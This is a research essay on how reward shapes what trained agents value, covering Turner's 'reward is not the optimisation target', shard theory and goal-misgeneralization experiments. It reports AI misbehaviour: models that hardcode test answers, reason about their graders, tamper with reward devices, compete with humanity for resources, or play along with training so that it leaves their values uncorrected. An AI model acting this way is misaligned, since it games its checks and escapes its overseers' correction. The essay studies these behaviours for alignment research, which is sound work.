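colour:   0.1 × 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.0
```

The designers wanted a robot that responds to apricots, and fuzzy skin is a better sign of an apricot than colour. The colour feature still gained twice as much weight as the skin feature because it was twice as active. If the same scene comes up again, the arm moves right 92% of the time. It does so 88% of the time for an orange cup that triggers only the colour feature, but 62% of the time for an apricot in light so poor that only the skin feature responds.

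The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, so a reward of 10 has the same effect whether it came from a program that inspected an image or from a person who lifted the fruit. A feature with a strength of 0 gains nothing, however large the reward. Early rewards also have a larger effect here. A second identical reward would add only about 0.08 and 0.15, because after the first the robot already moves right most of the time.

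Real networks have far more weights, and training also changes their features. Practical algorithms tend to replace the raw reward with the difference between it and the expected reward. In every case, designers could delete the reward program after training without changing how the policy runs.

### "Reward is not the optimisation target"

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) distinguishes two roles for reward: defining the task and leaving "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it efficiently. Since 2022, Alex Turner has argued that people who think about AI risk have taken the first role far too literally. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like one. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is useful because of what it makes the dog likely to do next, even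 though the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws.

Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target. To make this claim testable, Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. The apricot robot would qualify if it reliably chose an empty plate and a reward of 1 over a real apricot and a reward of 0. Turner doubts that training will usually produce such agents. The original argument was about policy-gradient methods like the one above.

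Part of the case follows from the algebra, since reward strengthens whatever was active when the agent earned it. While the robot is learning to serve fruit, its network mostly processes information about fruit, plates and its own gripper. A computation such as "do this because it will be rewarded" can gain strength only if it was already running and helped choose the action. Turner asks why we would expect that computation in particular. If the kitchen walls were blue, "do this because it will keep the walls blue" would be an equally odd guess.

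Turner disputes the common reply that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that get high reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who want many descendants, since it selected for having them. Instead, people want friends, food and music, and often use contraception. If the robot earns reward exactly when it serves an apricot, selecting for reward also selects for serving apricots and for anything else that always accompanies success. This seems right, but it shows only that selection doesn't distinguish between these goals, not which of them a network will learn.

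Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the policy with the highest reward, but these theorems typically assume that the agent tries every action in every situation again and again. Turner points out that an algorithm satisfying this assumption would make you travel across the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. No real agent explores like that, because many of the actions it would have to try would destroy it.

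Turner's remaining argument concerns an agent that can understand its own training. Suppose the robot already cares about serving apricots and discovers a button that delivers reward. It can predict that pressing the button will make it more likely to press it again, and that it will then serve fewer apricots. So it avoids the button, much as people who know what heroin does avoid trying it. But this works only if the robot cares about apricots and understands the button before first pressing it. An agent that presses the button earlier is rewarded for it and will press it more, which is roughly what happened with the blocks in REALab. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects.

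Turner does not hold that reward optimisers are impossible. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, maximises reward by definition, and some people seem to care about their own pleasure for its own sake.

### Many values at once

Turner and Quintin Pope began a research programme called shard theory to work out what reward installs in an agent, if not a single goal. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes its subject as the systematic relationship between an agent's reward schedule and its learned values. A shard is a computation that past rewards have strengthened and that influences what the agent does when certain situations trigger it.

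Udell's main example is a baby whose movements are at first close to random. Eventually a lollipop reaches its tongue, and the sugar sets off an innate reward circuit. The circuit has no way to identify which computation led to the reward, so it uses a crude rule, perhaps strengthening everything that was active over the last 30 seconds and hadn't been active just before. One of the strengthened computations makes the baby reach for bright red disks. Later, crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, and the reward strengthens the crying and the reaching together. Over the years, these computations combine into larger ones that respond to more situations and can involve a good deal of planning.

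The crude rule also strengthens twitches that had nothing to do with the lollipop. But twitches don't reliably lead to more sugar, so they gain little strength in the long run. Anything the network can represent that does raise the chance of reward, even slightly, keeps getting stronger. Udell therefore predicts that simple agents will learn many proxies at once. The two-weight robot is a tiny example, since it has learned to go for orange things and fuzzy things to different degrees. Rival views hold that training picks a single proxy more or less at random, or that the agent always learns to pursue reward itself.

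As an agent becomes more capable, these values start to affect one another through its plans. Udell imagines someone who turns down a place at a prestigious law school because they dislike their own egotism and expect the school to encourage it. This choice makes more sense if the person's values can influence which rewards they will be exposed to than if the person has one fixed goal that the degree would help achieve. Turner expects something similar in AI systems and finds it somewhat reassuring, because designers of an agent with many values don't have to get all of them right, as long as the ones that favour people are strong enough to survive.

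Nobody knows how strong a learned value would be. Turner worries that an agent could reason its way out of weak values, as when a person afraid of spiders decides that spiders are interesting and goes to therapy to lose the fear. An agent could lose its concern for human beings in the same way.

The theory's supporters also acknowledge gaps in it. Udell can't explain why people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, since the innate circuits that assign credit shouldn't improve with age. Udell also thinks the programme will probably fail, because ambitious new theories usually do. Critics add that nobody has precisely defined a shard or given a procedure for finding one in a network, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against shards. They also doubt that designers can control values through the reward schedule alone. Networks trained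 on identical data for a simple arithmetic task have learned different internal methods just because their random starting weights differed.

### Reading signals and reading concepts

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about the brain-like planning agent described in the first section. In *My AGI Threat Model*, the programmers choose the input to the agent's reward function. The function might check whether somebody is pressing a button, or run the camera image through a classifier. The value function takes its input from the concepts in the world-model that the agent learns from experience.

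Byrnes thinks the reward function and the learned value function are bound to differ because they take different inputs. You can like football because football is a concept in your model of the world, but you can't like or plan to bring about a pattern of sensations you have never conceived of, even if it would be very rewarding. Conversely, you may like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, or the idea of surgery to alter your own reward circuits, though a simple reward function can't evaluate either idea.

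One commenter objected that a difference in inputs proves very little, because a value function is meant to estimate total future reward, not to equal the reward function. Suppose an agent gets reward for being high up. Standing at the top of a slide then brings high reward but has low value, because the agent is about to be at the bottom. For any reward function and world-model there is a mathematically correct value function, and the learned one should be compared with that. Byrnes accepted the correction and now compares the value function with the sum of rewards. The point about unfamiliar ideas still holds, because when the agent considers a plan unlike any it has tried, its estimate has not been tested against past rewards.

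The estimate can also be wrong about familiar things. When a reward is larger than expected, the learning algorithm credits a concept that may not be the cause. Byrnes mentions the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took them for love, then found out she was coming down with flu. An artificial agent would make such mistakes too, and it would have no reason to avoid them, because it acquires all its desires through credit assignment.

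A single reward can also attach to several concepts that later come into conflict. Byrnes likes candy and also likes being healthy. When his desire for candy is weak, he can throw all the candy away for the sake of his health. Designers who want a balance between two motives may therefore get an agent in which one motive has disabled the other. The agent may also treat a means as an end. If programmers who want to stop climate change train it to do what they want, it may come to want to stop climate change even if they no longer do.

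Byrnes and Turner largely agree that an agent's values will differ from its reward. Byrnes sees this as a reason to expect dangerous agents by default, while Turner sees it as a reason to look for the reward schedules that would produce good ones.

### Can sensory rewards produce values about the world?

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One is that present methods, if they work at all, can at best align an agent with functions of its sensory data and its reward. For any function of a webcam image, he argues, some worlds in which the webcam shows the right picture are unsafe for the people outside the frame, and a powerful agent aligned with that function would find those worlds. He also says that nobody knows how to align an agent with the things in the world that produce the image.

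Turner doesn't dispute the point about webcams, which the photograph in the drawer illustrates, but does dispute the assumption that training on a sensory reward tends to produce an agent that cares about sensory reward. We don't know how to make an agent care about either apricots or its camera image. If the robot's network contains features for both, a reward can strengthen both, and it is an open question which will influence the robot's behavior more.

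Turner then offers humans as an example of sensory rewards leading to values about the world. Human genes have to build a reward system before the brain has learned anything. The outer layer of the brain, where most learned concepts are probably stored, seems to start out more or less random in its details, so the concept of a dog or of death will end up in different cells in different people. The genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and makes them afraid. Programmers who want an AI to value trees face the same problem, because they can't know in advance where its network will represent trees.

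The genes can connect reward directly to the senses. Cells in the retina are in predictable places, so the genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces and connect that detector to reward. Yet people who grew up with such rewards care about their actual dogs and families. Few parents would agree to have their children killed in exchange for a convincing lifelong film of the children being happy. If Turner is right about the genes, billions of people have come to care about things in the world through sensory rewards, by something like the process that Yudkowsky says nobody has a method for.

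Turner has argued that genes probably can't find a concept, such as the idea of a person, by its rough distance from the brain areas that process edges and shapes. People born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual location would miss the concept, and they would lose any values that depended on it. Yet they plainly care about other people as much as anyone does. Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that genes can locate such concepts, raised it to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, lowered it to 3%, and raised it to 30% in October 2024. The last change followed the invention of gradient routing, a training technique that confines chosen kinds of learning to chosen parts of a network. If programmers can decide roughly where a concept will form, perhaps genes can too.

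The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used evidence from behaviour genetics to dispute the view that genes set up only a few crude reward circuits and experience does the rest. Many human values are substantially heritable, meaning that much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, and heritability tends to rise with age. Miller argued that it should fall with age if that view were right. Brain-imaging studies also find genetic influence on structure throughout the brain, not only in the older regions that contain the reward circuits. Genes also build hearts and retinas without access to a finished one, so it isn't clear why they would need to locate a finished concept.

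Pope answered that shard theory describes how genes affect values, and is compatible with a large effect. Pope's rough guess is that genes account for half of the variation in a typical trait. Byrnes finds the rise with age unsurprising. Someone whose innate rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing may never encounter such ideas in a sheltered childhood. Over later decades they will come across many people, books and places, and tend to settle on the ones that suit them.

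These answers deal with the heritability figures fairly well, but they leave open the larger question of how elaborate the innate rewards are. Byrnes guesses that a description of human reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while a description of everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. The reward circuits evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has yet written that description. Someone who rewarded an AI whenever a camera detected a smile would be using the equivalent of one line, without knowing whether the others matter.

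The human case therefore counts against the claim that sensory rewards can only produce an interest in sensations, but it doesn't supply the method that Yudkowsky says is missing. Turner more or less concedes this when he describes the central problem as working out how to predict and control which values a reward schedule produces. Evidence from humans also doesn't settle how an artificial network will generalise, since the network has a different structure, different experience and no childhood.

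### Turner's case against the split

Turner draws on his view of reward to criticize the distinction between outer and inner alignment in the 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Under the plan he criticizes, designers first find an objective that captures what they want, then build an agent that cares only about that objective. Turner thinks both steps are harder than the problem they are supposed to solve.

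If the designers succeed at the second half, the robot will care only about how highly a judge rates its plans for serving apricots, and not about apricots themselves. If any plan would get a higher rating by confusing the judge, a sufficiently clever robot will look for it, so the judge has to withstand everything the robot can think of. Turner compares this to building a superintelligent sociopath who only wants to make toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds, when it would be wiser to build something that likes diamonds.

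No physical reward could pass the test anyway. Suppose a device in the kitchen outputs high numbers only when good things are happening. An agent that wants high numbers can always do better by modifying the device. A penalty for tampering doesn't help for long, because it applies only until the agent has finished the modification, and after that the numbers stay high forever.

Turner also argues that people are inner misaligned relative to their own reward circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, isn't maximising any simple function of his future rewards. If the only minds known to have human values got them through inner misalignment, which is classed as a failure, then trying to eliminate it may rule out the only route known to work. The apricot robot in the first section is a small example of this failure being useful.

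Turner cites a medical case from 1986 to show what happens when people do pursue their reward circuits. Doctors had placed an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain and given her a control for it. The stimulation was also pleasurable, and over two years she neglected her family, hygiene and health, and developed an open sore on the finger that adjusted the current. The case shows that human reward circuits aren't safe to maximise. But it also poses a problem for Turner's argument about the button, because the woman had ordinary adult values before she got the control, and they didn't stop her from using it.

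Some of the opposition is mild. Rohin Shah, who thinks sorting failures into inner and outer is misguided, compares the idea that training optimises for reward to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics. In his analogy, the first idea is wrong in detail but still convenient for many purposes, provided you remember where it fails. Turner accepts it for chess, where the board is fully visible and a program can check who won. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", now thinks their biggest flaw is that they presume a particular plan, which is to find an aligned reward and then a model that optimises it.

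Hubinger's current reading of the terms is also looser than the one Turner attacks. Suppose a person watches a robot through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. The robot could fool the person by putting a display in the window. That needn't matter on Hubinger's reading, as long as training produces a robot that wants gold coins. Hubinger would still expect designers to need more rewards than this, for instance to rule out an interest in silver coins. On this reading, he and Turner don't disagree about much.

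A more serious criticism is that the chisel view makes alignment look harder. One reviewer of the essay agreed that rewards shape networks without determining their goals, and concluded that designers have even less control over the result than they thought. Turner's optimism depends on being able to learn how the shaping works. He gave the chisel view about a year to lead to experimental findings that wouldn't have been made without it. The experiments on predicting values from the training schedule, described later, are partly a response to that challenge.

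Other critics doubt that designers can do without a reliable judge. The judge must handle the situations that ordinary training produces, though it may not need to withstand every trick a superintelligence could invent. If the robot hides an apricot from the camera or the program freezes for a few minutes, the agent will receive wrong rewards, and each one will strengthen some tendency in the agent. An agent that starts with a good value can therefore drift away from it. For observation-based rewards, this criticism seems to deserve more weight than Turner gives it, because a limited view produces the same error whenever the same situation recurs.

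### Agents that want the reward

The best-known argument that advanced agents will seek reward is in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know what determines its reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has experienced. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads.

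The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or the number the camera sees by holding a card with a 1 on it between the camera and the box. If the reward goes to 1, it depends on what the camera sees, and the agent can get the most reward by controlling that. The agent would also have reason to keep anyone from interfering, and it could always do something more to reduce the remaining risk. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would end up competing with humanity for energy and other resources, and that it would win.

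"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" explicitly assumes that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, and that it plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of an experiment. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers had in mind, and that it gives up little reward by running the experiment with the card. The last two assumptions are that the agent's actions are varied enough to make an intervention possible, and that an agent far more capable than people can beat them when winning is possible.

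The argument behind this list assumes that the agent infers what it should pursue from past rewards, and Turner objects to that assumption. A policy-gradient update instead strengthens whatever computations were active, which may produce a robot that likes fruit and has no hypotheses about reward. The original argument is much stronger when designers build an agent that predicts its reward and plans to increase it, as in the theoretical work behind the delusion box.

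Training on many different tasks may narrow the gap between these cases. In one kitchen, many features accompany reward. If the same network also has to solve mazes, write sonnets and fix software, few features accompany reward in every task, and one of them is whatever the scoring process checks for. Training would favour networks that represent the scoring process and aim at it. Turner recognised this possibility in 2022, but pointed out that broad training equally favours agents that just do each task. A comment under *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that learning to learn undermines Turner's thesis even for policy-gradient methods. Jan Leike's policy, which has to estimate a reward it never sees, is an example.

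One way to make progress is to show agents their reward, which training normally withholds. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger proposes adding the previous step's reward to the agent's observations, training it as usual, and then altering the displayed reward in a test. The agent would need memory to track its total reward. In the kitchen, a panel on the wall could show a 1 after every apricot during training. In the test, it would show a 1 for tangerines and a 0 for apricots.

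| What the robot does in the test | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Keeps serving apricots | Training stored the goal in the network |
| Serves neither fruit well | Probably the same, with the odd readings causing confusion |
| Switches to tangerines | The robot uses the panel to work out what to pursue |

A robot that switched to tangerines might want high numbers on the panel, or it might treat the panel as a good guide to what its designers want. To tell which, the experimenters could leave a marker pen next to the panel and see whether the robot uses it to change the numbers. Running the experiment with capable agents is also risky, because they might come to care about the panel itself. Similarly, if our ancestors had seen a small light whenever they did something that would increase their number of descendants, they might have come to care about the light.

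### What language models know about reward

Large language models can have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, because they have already trained on text that describes rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Rewards can then strengthen those thoughts. For this reason, Turner withdrew one of the 2022 arguments in 2025. It had assumed that agents have no thoughts about reward early in training, when their values form. Turner also worries that models have learned from their training text that clever AIs always pursue reward, and that they may act accordingly once they see themselves as clever AIs.

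Even so, Turner continued to predict that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser. Language models in 2025 often cheated at programming tasks, for example by writing out the answers a test expected instead of a program that computes them. People call this reward hacking, but Turner distinguishes it from reward optimisation. The model has found an unintended way to complete the task, but it need not be aiming for high reward. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model training that nudged it towards editing its own reward function, but it did so in well under 1% of trials when given the chance.

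This distinction is harder to apply than it looks. A model that writes out the expected answers gets its reward without doing what anyone wanted, which comes close to preferring the reward to the task. Turner's proposed test therefore also requires the agent to tamper with or deceive the reward process itself. It must do so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been told or specifically trained to maximise reward. These requirements are strict enough that an agent could be quite dangerous without meeting them.

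By 2026, researchers were finding more cases of models reasoning about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that works out what its grader will favour and aims for that instead of the behaviour its designers intended. It notes that checkpoints of several frontier models, saved partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would favour without special prompting. OpenAI describes a broader habit that it calls metagaming. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, some of its models' reasoning was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training or in an alignment test.

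Models can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes a case in which a model correctly recognises an alignment test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following any instruction. A reward-seeker pursues its own estimate of the reward, so it can misgeneralise like any other agent.

Written reasoning about reward is weak evidence of a model's ultimate goals. Turner lists several possible explanations for a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean "doing well", or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. Reward may also be a means to another of its goals, or a goal in itself. These explanations call for different remedies, but they can all produce the same sentence and behaviour.

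A model that understood how training works might want reward as a means of protecting its values. If it could predict that low rewards would weaken a value it already held, it might give the answers its grader favours so that training leaves the value alone. The model would be treating reward much as Turner does, as something that changes a network, rather than seeking reward in the usual sense. Like the person who turns down the law school or the robot that leaves the button alone, it would be protecting its current values. Turner expects agents with good values to protect those values from later training, but grants that a clever agent with bad values could probably do the same. Designers would then have less chance to correct a mistaken value late in training, and the rewards given before the model understands its situation would matter more.

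## Experiments on which goal an agent carries into a new world

Two goals can earn the same reward throughout training but lead to different behavior in a new world. Most experiments on which goal the agent then pursues share a design. Researchers build training levels in which a proxy always accompanies whatever earns the reward. Then they stop training, separate the two and watch where the agent goes. With the apricot robots, this would mean training on the situations where all three behave alike and testing on the rest.

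The early experiments used small networks and simple video games. Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on much larger models that control robot arms.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, along with a formal definition meant to separate wrong goals from lost skills. They borrowed a distinction between agents, which steer towards some outcome, and devices, which follow a fixed rule for reacting to each observation. For any recorded run, we can ask which description makes it more probable:

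```
P(run | agent)  = Σ P(run | R) · P(R),   summed over candidate reward functions R
P(run | device) = Σ P(run | d) · P(d),   summed over candidate fixed rules d
```

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and its runs are, on average, more probable under the agent description.

They tried this on runs through a 20-by-20 grid, which they had scripted to be clear cases. One script took the shortest path to the place where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of its probability was about 14 under the agent description and 30 under the device description, so the method classified it as an agent with near certainty. Another script moved at random unless it crossed a path it had memorised. Its values were 72 under the agent description and 69 under the device description, and the method gave it a 7% chance of being an agent. The sums are far too large to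 compute for a video game played from pixels, so Langosco and colleagues relied on simpler signs of lost skill there, such as the character dying or getting stuck.

They also listed two conditions that must hold for a goal to misgeneralise. Training must be varied enough to teach general skills, because otherwise agents tend to memorise sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy that matches reward in training but not in the test. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions, but neither determines whether the agent will learn the proxy.

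### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A program generates the levels. In each one, the character starts on the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin.

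Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and the agents became good at it. When the researchers then put the coin at a random accessible spot, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before.

An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the real coin less often than that, so they may have had a slight interest in it. In *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The difference may come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters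 and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The cleanest comparison is in *Goal Misgeneralization*, in which Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. The same agents earned almost equal reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. The three comparisons give slightly different results, partly because they use different baselines, but the coin attracted the agents only weakly, if at all.

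When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

It is a bit surprising that 2% made such a difference. An agent that misses 41% of misplaced coins, as Armstrong's did, would lose only 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.8% of its reward in those training levels, so training on average reward gives only a small advantage to the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when the situations that distinguish two goals are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal can still be close to optimal. The theorem motivates a different training objective, a remedy discussed later. In CoinRun, the researchers also knew exactly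 what to vary, because they had set up the proxy themselves.

### An actor and a critic that disagree

The CoinRun agent has an actor and a critic, which share the layers that process the image. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function used to improve the policy during training. We might expect both to have learned the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, which seemed to be the wall at the end of the level.

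In the next experiment, the end wall was permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. In all 114 runs in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This behaviour fits "move right" better than "go to the wall", so the actor had learned moving right as a proxy for reaching the wall, which was itself the critic's proxy for getting the coin.

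The CoinRun actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues point out that such an agent could misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true value function. This matters for definitions of inner alignment based only on the value function, such as Byrnes's definition for an agent that uses its value function to choose plans.

### Cheese, coloured lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved it, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. How much variety in training it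 takes to stop an agent from relying on a proxy evidently depends on the game. Other researchers later looked for the goal inside a network trained in a similar maze.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. The rewarded object in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward was consistent with either goal.

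The last game shows that an agent can learn a proxy that doesn't match the goal perfectly. The agent walks around a maze with keys and chests, and earns reward only for opening a chest, which uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

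Sometimes the agent got distracted by the inventory, a row of icons in the corner of the screen showing the keys it already had, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the icons. To an agent that receives only pixels, a key in the maze and a key icon look similar. This unplanned behavior is probably the closest any of these experiments came to the apricot robot that pursues images of apricots.

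### A thousand agents and a yellow line

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes to see whether the results with the gem and the line arose because these networks favour colour over shape. It found that the explanation was mostly more mundane.

They first looked at what the original agent received. The game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly. They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used a small maze with no dead ends, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

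The researchers measured each agent's skill by how quickly it reached either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps and a random one about 96. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. Agents on their way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference.

As in the original result, most of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed had a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, which raised the question of whether they had learned about shape after all.

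A computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. On a black background, a network can therefore find a yellow line by its red numbers, its green numbers or both, and any of these earns the same reward in training. A network that relies on the green numbers can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Likewise, one that relies on the red numbers can't detect a green line. An apparent preference for colour over shape may just reflect which numbers the network happened to use.

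To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red predicted how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line, then the red line, then the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

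The random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on, determined which of two objects an agent would pursue. Langosco and colleagues had found consistent results across seeds when agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, but agents that behaved alike in that test behaved differently when the line was green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which shows up in all three colour channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. Another did worse than chance when offered pure red, green or blue lines, but strongly favoured purple ones. If an unusual goal turns up once in 500 training runs, testing a handful of agents will normally miss it. The mazes were very simple, though, and they expect that agents trained on richer images might have real preferences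 about shape and colour.

### Following a bad guide

Researchers had deliberately built a proxy into all of those games, but one example in *Goal Misgeneralization* arose by accident, in an agent that another team had trained to learn from its companions. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres, which it must visit in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In training, an expert bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, and the bot might disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route.

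Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot around the obstacles, losing more and more reward, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost skill and got stuck near one edge of the map, but it lost much less reward.

This agent also received its past rewards as an observation, much as Hubinger proposed for testing whether agents seek reward, so it could in principle have noticed the losses and started exploring. But whenever a bot had been present in training, following it had been right, so the agent had never learned to stop following in response to bad rewards. Letting an agent observe its reward isn't enough to make the agent act on it. Training also encouraged following by requiring the agent to predict the bot's position, although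 the agent earned no reward for following.

### When success changes the situation

An agent can create a new situation by being good at its task. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, a 14-by-14 grid contains five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point of reward for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If it has a shield, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples once the monsters are gone.

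Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Some monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on short episodes rarely learns what to do without them. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, even though picking up a shield had never earned it a reward. It still ate some apples, but fewer than the agents trained on longer episodes. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

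In the third world, the agent earns 1 for each tree it cuts down on a grid that can hold ten. New trees appear with a probability that depends on n, the number still standing:

```
P(new tree) = max( 0.000001,  0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11) )
```

With nine trees standing, the chance that a new one grows is about 29% per step. With one tree it is 9%, and with none it is one in a million. An agent that wants wood in the long run should therefore leave most of the trees alone.

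This agent learned continuously in a world that never reset. At first it was so clumsy that getting faster at cutting trees always brought more reward. It got faster, cut down all the trees in most copies of the world, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare the trees when there were six or fewer and to cut eagerly when there were seven or more. In versions where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered.

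Shah and colleagues interpret the period of deforestation as pursuit of the goal "cut trees as fast as possible", which had fitted all the agent's experience up to then. Their definition requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal, and it is debatable whether this agent could have managed a forest before it had ever run out of trees, so this case is less convincing than the others. Either way, continued training repaired the agent, but only in a world that could recover from the mistake.

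### Robots that take instructions

Goals can misgeneralise without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknowns whose values it had to ask the user for. When a problem had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked what 6 was before answering.

Recent tests apply the earlier design to physical robots and much larger networks. The networks are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In training, something visible in the scene goes together with the instruction, and in the test the two conflict. Developers usually start from a network that already handles images and text, and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Because the models learn from demonstrations rather than reward, the tests below can't show how reward shapes goals.

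Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a model called π0 on demonstrations of two instructions, each filmed from a different side. When they gave a real robot arm one of the instructions but filmed it from the wrong side, it often carried out the task filmed from that side in training, and it succeeded at the instructed task only 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, the arm stopped doing the wrong task and its success rate rose to 75%.

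They explain this with a simple model. Suppose the training data consist of two equally large collections that share no tasks and no camera positions. Within each collection, tasks and positions vary independently. A measure of how strongly tasks and positions are linked across the whole dataset, running from 0 to 1, is then

```
link = 4 / (4 + D)
```

where D adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of tasks and positions in both collections. With one task and one position in each, D is 0 and the link is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common positions in each, D is 4 and the link drops to one half.

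Varying the camera position during training helps only if the position doesn't depend on the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 in simulation but gave every task its own position, one model's success rate fell to zero in tests that paired tasks with other tasks' positions. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels had the same weakness, because almost everything varied between levels except that the coin was always at the end.

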